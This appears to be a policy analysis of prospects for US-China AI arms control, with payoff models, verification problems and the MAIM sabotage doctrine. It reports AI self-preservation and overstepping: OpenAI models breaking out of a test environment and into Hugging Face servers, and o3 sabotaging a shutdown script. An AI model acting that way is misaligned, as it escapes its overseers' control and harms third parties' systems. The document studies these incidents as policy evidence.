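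### Belief in a shared danger

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan on governing AI. Qing Yuan warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraint. The essay added that in an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly improve themselves, they might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on such risks in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same post cautions that the essay may express only the journal's view and doesn't call for slowing down.

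Qing Yuan also blamed export controls for destroying trust and urged governments not to put their own security above that of others. That advice is close to Palme's doctrine, and the essay quotes a July speech in which Xi said AI should help maintain "common security". But Chinese officials use that phrase about many subjects, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits.

Other Chinese officials have different priorities. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six risks from AI, including risks to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). In the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Thorbecke points out that Chen put deepfakes and influence operations first, cyberattacks second, and did not mention human extinction. According to the column, Beijing's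 more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the failures that worry American researchers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the government's AI safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar official statements, including one about AI turning into a "runaway wild horse". Officials did make these statements, though MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has a reason to look for them.

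American officials have shifted too. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In June 2026 the administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that the model frightened officials into opening talks with China.

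In July 2026 an accident gave both countries the same warning. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws, with their safeguards relaxed and no direct access to the internet. The models broke out of the test environment and got online. They inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website treated this as evidence that the danger was real, but blamed the United States for caring too little about safety. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, drew a different lesson, noting that a Chinese open model had helped contain the intrusion.

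The first condition therefore partly holds. Both governments say that AI could escape control, but neither has acted as if that danger outweighed the danger of falling behind. They agree more fully about the danger of terrorists and criminals using AI, which is enough for narrower steps.

### Why agreeing on the danger is not enough

Two governments can both believe that AI is dangerous and still race, because their choices depend on how dangerous they think it is. Suppose that, to each government, joint restraint is worth 4, winning a race is worth 10, losing is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −90. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

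If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent when one state races and 15 per cent when both do, a state that races alone can expect a payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, while the other can expect −18. If both race, the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing cancel out, so each can expect −0.15 × 90 = −13.5. In the tables, A's payoff comes first and higher numbers are better.

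| Catastrophe: 10% or 15% | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | −18, 0 |
| A races | 0, −18 | −13.5, −13.5 |

If one state holds back, the other does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 4 rather than the 0 it would get by racing. This is a stag hunt, and each state will hold back if it thinks the other is at least 53 per cent likely to do the same. The result changes if the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent when one state races and 3 per cent when both do.

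| Catastrophe: 2% or 3% | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | −11.6, 8 |
| A races | 8, −11.6 | −2.7, −2.7 |

The payoff for racing alone is now 8, so each state races whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but with these payoffs it stops being one when the chance of catastrophe from a single racer passes 6 per cent.

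The two governments may also disagree about the odds. Suppose A believes the higher figures, B believes the lower ones, and each knows what the other thinks. B will race whatever A does. A expects this and races too, because −13.5 is better than −18. They race even though both believe that a race could end in catastrophe and A prefers joint restraint to winning.

Experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, has put the chance of AI slipping entirely out of control at 10 to 20 per cent, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Scholars also disagree about which game-theory model fits the AI race. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) argues that racing is plausibly the better choice whatever a rival does,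 but admits that he hasn't proved it. He cites a model by Abraham and colleagues that produces a prisoner's dilemma for some values and a stag hunt for others, and an argument by Katzke and Futerman that a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust.

Inspections can be enough in a stag hunt, because each state prefers to hold back once it is sure the other will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors must also be able to catch cheating early enough for the other state to deny the cheater what it hoped to gain.

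### Who expects to win

American leaders have some reason to think they can win. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) cites an estimate that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The United States also has an advantage in computing power, because its companies still dominate the production of advanced AI chips, according to ChinaFile.

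Chinese commentators emphasize how fast their companies are catching up. Zhou Li wrote in September that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July, ranked fourth of 189 models in one independent comparison. He concluded that the gap was still narrowing. Both sides can therefore find reason to hope, the Americans in their chips and the Chinese in their recent models. Similar hopes helped prevent a ban on multiple warheads in 1970.

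Confidence in winning the race can prevent a deal even when verification is perfect. In the low-risk version of the example, suppose the leading state expects to win nine times out of ten if both race. Its expected payoff from racing is 0.97 × 8 − 0.03 × 90, or about 5, so it prefers racing to joint restraint, which is worth 4. At the higher risks, the same confident state expects −6.7 from racing and prefers the treaty.

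A smaller gap might make the leader less confident, but it might also make the race more dangerous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a race is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. It also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that Washington and Moscow agreed to restrict the spread of nuclear weapons only after they became vulnerable to each other. Neither the United States nor China yet seems to think AI has made it vulnerable to the other, so this condition fails.

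### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists want to create that vulnerability deliberately. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a doctrine of "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction.

The argument assumes that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could dominate all others. A rival that saw a project to build it nearing success would therefore have a strong reason to stop it. The rival could steal secrets, corrupt the training run, attack the data centre through its software or power supply, or, as a last resort, bomb it. If every state expects its rivals to do this, none can count on gaining a monopoly, and each has a reason to hold back or negotiate.

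In the low-risk example, racing alone is worth 8 and restraint is worth 4. Suppose successful sabotage leaves the racer with −5. If the chance of successful sabotage is *s*, racing is worth 8(1 − *s*) − 5*s* on average, so restraint becomes the better choice once *s* exceeds about 31 per cent.

Critics doubt that the threat would work like nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but under MAIM a state has to act first, on its own judgement that a rival's training run has become intolerable. That judgement may be wrong, and the rival may not know which training runs would provoke a response. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

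Cold War arms controllers wanted each side to protect its retaliatory forces so that neither felt pressure to strike first. MAIM, by contrast, works only while data centres remain exposed to sabotage. A state that fears sabotage will disperse, bury or hide its computers, which gives its rival a reason to strike before they are out of reach. Schelling described the same pressure in the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Hatz also summarizes a proposal by Baum and colleagues to threaten retaliation for attacks on vital AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist. This proposal conflicts with MAIM, because deterring attacks on data centres would also protect a state that was using them to seek dominance.

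MAIM gives a reason to doubt that a leader would benefit from winning. The argument is most plausible while advanced training needs a few very large sites, and it would weaken if developers learned to do the same training with less infrastructure.

### What outsiders can check

Most plans for limiting AI start with computing power because the equipment is physical. Finke takes a proposal by Scher and colleagues (2025) as his model. It would cap the computing power a developer may use to train one system. Training the largest systems takes a great many specialized chips. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor generates, and satellites can find such a site, just as they found missile silos during the Cold War.

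Satellites cannot show what AI chips are doing, such as whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Dasdan adds that developers can conceal training runs and instantly copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that counting algorithms and working out everything each one can do is much harder than counting missiles.

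A ceiling on computing would also share a weakness of the 1972 Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers but did not stop both sides from putting more warheads on each missile. Finke acknowledges that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a fixed ceiling. If developers halved the computing needed for a given result every year, then after three years the ceiling would allow a model that would have needed eight times as much computing when the treaty began. To hold capabilities steady, negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit and agree each time on how much algorithms had improved.

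Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more, but they would raise the problem that Coe and Vaynman identified. A visit that confirmed the size of a training run could also help a rival steal an unreleased model or plan an attack on the site, and it could expose any customers' records or military work held there. The best inspection would therefore reveal only one number, just as the X-rays of missile canisters at Votkinsk were meant to establish only one fact. Engineers would have to build equipment that both governments trusted to measure computing without revealing the computing's purpose.

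Some researchers would let the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. This would provide the enforcement that Cold War treaties lacked. But if the same chips ran banks and hospitals, a rival could also disrupt a country's economy by withholding its key. Finke assumes that no such system exists, which leaves damage to a state's reputation as the main penalty for cheating.

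He also considers how a treaty should end. None of the eight arms and environmental regimes he surveyed set conditions for the whole agreement to lapse. He recommends a fixed period of restraint, after which a new international organization would say what developers must achieve before the limits are relaxed. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with six under the ABM Treaty. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the parties could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The short notice period would also let a government abandon the treaty fairly quickly.

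The condition holds in part for very large training runs, but fails for smaller ones and for what people do with a finished model. Incident reports are a little easier to check, because a government can compare some of them with damage on its own networks.

### Separating AI from the rest of the rivalry

The superpowers could give up nationwide missile defences without giving up anything their factories or hospitals used. Sullivan notes that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between power stations and weapons, which international inspectors have long experience policing. AI has no such line, and *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives the example of a model that drafts a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with nothing for an inspector to see.

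A limit on models would therefore restrict economic growth as well as military power. Dasdan argues that the economic and military motives reinforce each other, since companies seeking profit and armed forces seeking advantage would each carry on if the other stopped. He also points out that building advanced AI brings prestige, whereas making chemical or biological weapons brings disgrace. The condition does not hold for the models themselves.

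Governments can still restrict particular uses of AI, much as the 1963 test ban prohibited some nuclear explosions but not the weapons themselves. Biden and Xi, for example, promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Sullivan says this took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and China did not want to differ visibly from Russia. Brookings concludes more modestly that the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce a policy each already wanted. Either way, they did not have to settle their disputes over chips or Taiwan first.

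### Private companies and open models

Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, but many people can use models that are nearly as good. China's leading developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, alter and run them. According to *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026), Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies.

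A developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights, and users can remove its safeguards without the developer knowing. If open models stay about seven months behind the leading models, a dangerous capability that first appears in a closed American model in January could be available to download in August. Seven months is a general estimate, and a particular capability might spread faster or slower. A Chinese developer could also try to remove the capability before release. But two governments that agreed to control a capability might have less than a year before they could no longer control it. By comparison, fifteen years passed between the Soviet Union's first atomic test and China's.

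Private ownership of AI laboratories is less of an obstacle to a treaty than it seems, because a government that can order companies to restrict their models could also make them obey a treaty. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, the American government sent the company a letter ordering it to restrict foreign access to Fable 5 and the stronger Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

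The two governments could thus control the newest closed models, so the condition holds in part. It would hold more fully if Chinese companies kept their best models closed, but Brookings warns that Beijing would see American pressure to do so as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry. The Trump administration has also encouraged open models in the United States.

### Hawks with no budget to lose

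Melvin Laird accepted low limits on missile defence because the Senate would not pay for the race he wanted. American AI companies raise most of their money from investors, so hawks can keep the race going without winning a close vote in Congress. These hawks have less reason than Laird did to settle for equality with a rival.

Some of them nevertheless support talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants tighter controls on chips and says these would not rule out cooperation on safety. Sullivan worked to preserve the American lead and thinks it would be "deeply irresponsible" for the two countries to race without discussing the risks. Both can support an incident channel because it would not slow the United States.

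Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing AI development to "pace the frontier", and his competitors Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Chinese officials had reason to suspect that Anthropic wanted everyone to slow down while it was ahead. In May, according to Fudan University, the company had warned that Chinese laboratories could exploit loopholes in export controls to cut the American lead to a few months.

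China's security officials have their own reason to want AI controlled, since they think it could threaten Communist Party rule. They are therefore likely to support strict rules at home, but this concern gives them no reason to accept limits that preserve an American lead. The condition that hawks in both countries can accept cooperation thus holds for narrow steps but not for limits on development.

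### Scientists, and what it takes to keep a rival safe

Chinese and American experts have discussed loss of control, cyberattacks, biological threats and the meaning of basic terms at unofficial meetings, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Many of them have similar worries whatever their politics. But Xiao writes that researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that some fear taking part could cause them trouble with future travel. She also describes an "expertise-authority gap", because the people who understand advanced models mostly work in companies and universities, while officials make the decisions. Yang reports that, for now, the new incident channel amounts to a line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical staff.

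To study how much such contacts matter, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared cases in which the United States helped, or failed to help, the Soviet Union, Russia and China make their nuclear weapons safer, in work from 2024 that Hatz summarizes. One safety technology he studied was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Putting such locks on Soviet weapons would also make the United States safer, because without them a rebellious officer could start a war that neither government wanted.

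Ding found that a safety technology's complexity and the level of trust between states both affected whether they could share it. A government can explain a simple device in general terms and leave its rival to build one. With a complex device, engineers from both sides have to work together, and each side may expose secrets about its weapons. Sharing complex safety technology therefore requires more trust, which rivals have little of.

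RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of locks on nuclear weapons to AI. Earlier contact between specialists helped the United States share the technology with the Soviet Union, while a lack of contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances favoured it. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

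AI safety seems closer to Ding's complex cases. Developers can use the same training method to make a model refuse dangerous requests or repeat party doctrine. A test of whether a model can break into computers can also help someone train it to do so. RAND therefore prefers to begin with risk management and incident reporting, and notes that all three of China's main AI regulations already required some form of reporting. Cooperation on these topics would reveal little, but it would not repair an unsafe model. If Ding is right, its main value may be to help specialists get to know one another before they need to share something more sensitive.

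The condition holds in part, because official talks exist and the experts share some vocabulary. The United States and the Soviet Union reached the Accidents Measures Agreement in 1971, while their specialists were negotiating on strategic weapons. American and Chinese officials have had far less practice negotiating with each other.

### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Dodge and Hochberg would reject cooperation with China on AI. They argue that Beijing wants AI agreements because it intends to cheat while American courts and officials make American companies comply. They compare this expected cheating to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet violations during the Cold War. They also think China wants to slow the United States so that it can catch up. They want the United States to move as fast as possible instead, and to deny China chips, software, cloud computing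 and skilled workers.

The argument about cheating is strongest against agreements that nobody can check, and the biological weapons convention supports it. It is weaker against limits a rival can check, as the INF inspections and the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar showed. An open society is at a disadvantage, because journalists and employees are more likely to expose a secret American programme than a Chinese one. That is a reason to demand more inspection in a treaty, or to reject a treaty that cannot provide it.

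China rejected the American calls of September 2026 for slower development. This does not fit very well with the claim that it mainly wanted an agreement to slow the United States. Chinese leaders may have thought they could catch up without a deal, or that a mutual slowdown would keep them in second place, as Soviet leaders feared in the 1960s.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy of denial also depends on being able to track chips. They describe smuggling through Singapore and attempts by Chinese organizations to get access to restricted chips through cloud services. They take these leaks as proof that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but the leaks also weaken their policy. Better tracking would help enforce either one, although enforcing a treaty would also require knowing what the chips were being used for.

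Keeping chips from China would not make American models safer. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It did so in 79 of 100 runs when it wasn't told to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such models is very important. But if the danger lies partly in the models themselves, developing them as quickly as possible increases it.

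Yang objects to the nuclear comparison for a different reason. Nuclear weapons belong to a few states, stay in known places and are under a chain of command, which is not true of most AI risks. He thinks AI risk is more like a pathogen and wants an early-warning system instead of a symbolic hotline. The pathogen comparison suits open models well, since they spread from user to user and governments cannot recall them. Public health officials also know how to share information about a threat that no single party controls.

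But early warning relies on governments to report their own embarrassing failures, and Moscow hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak for 13 years. The pathogen comparison also says little about the race between laboratories, because no one expects to gain dominance from having a disease outbreak first, as they might from building advanced AI first. Arms control is a better guide to that race, while public health is more useful for understanding what happens once a model is loose.

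Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on more limited grounds. She reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found that many of the uses don't require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history supplies terms for describing rivalry, examples of what went wrong, and evidence that governments once took very ambitious plans seriously. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Her sample included only works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so it likely contained more supporters of the comparison than opponents. Her point still answers the common objection that AI is too different from nuclear technology. Sullivan lists five differences from nuclear arms control, including private development and uncertainty about how far AI will advance, and concludes that the two governments should start talking sooner because agreements will take longer to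 work out.
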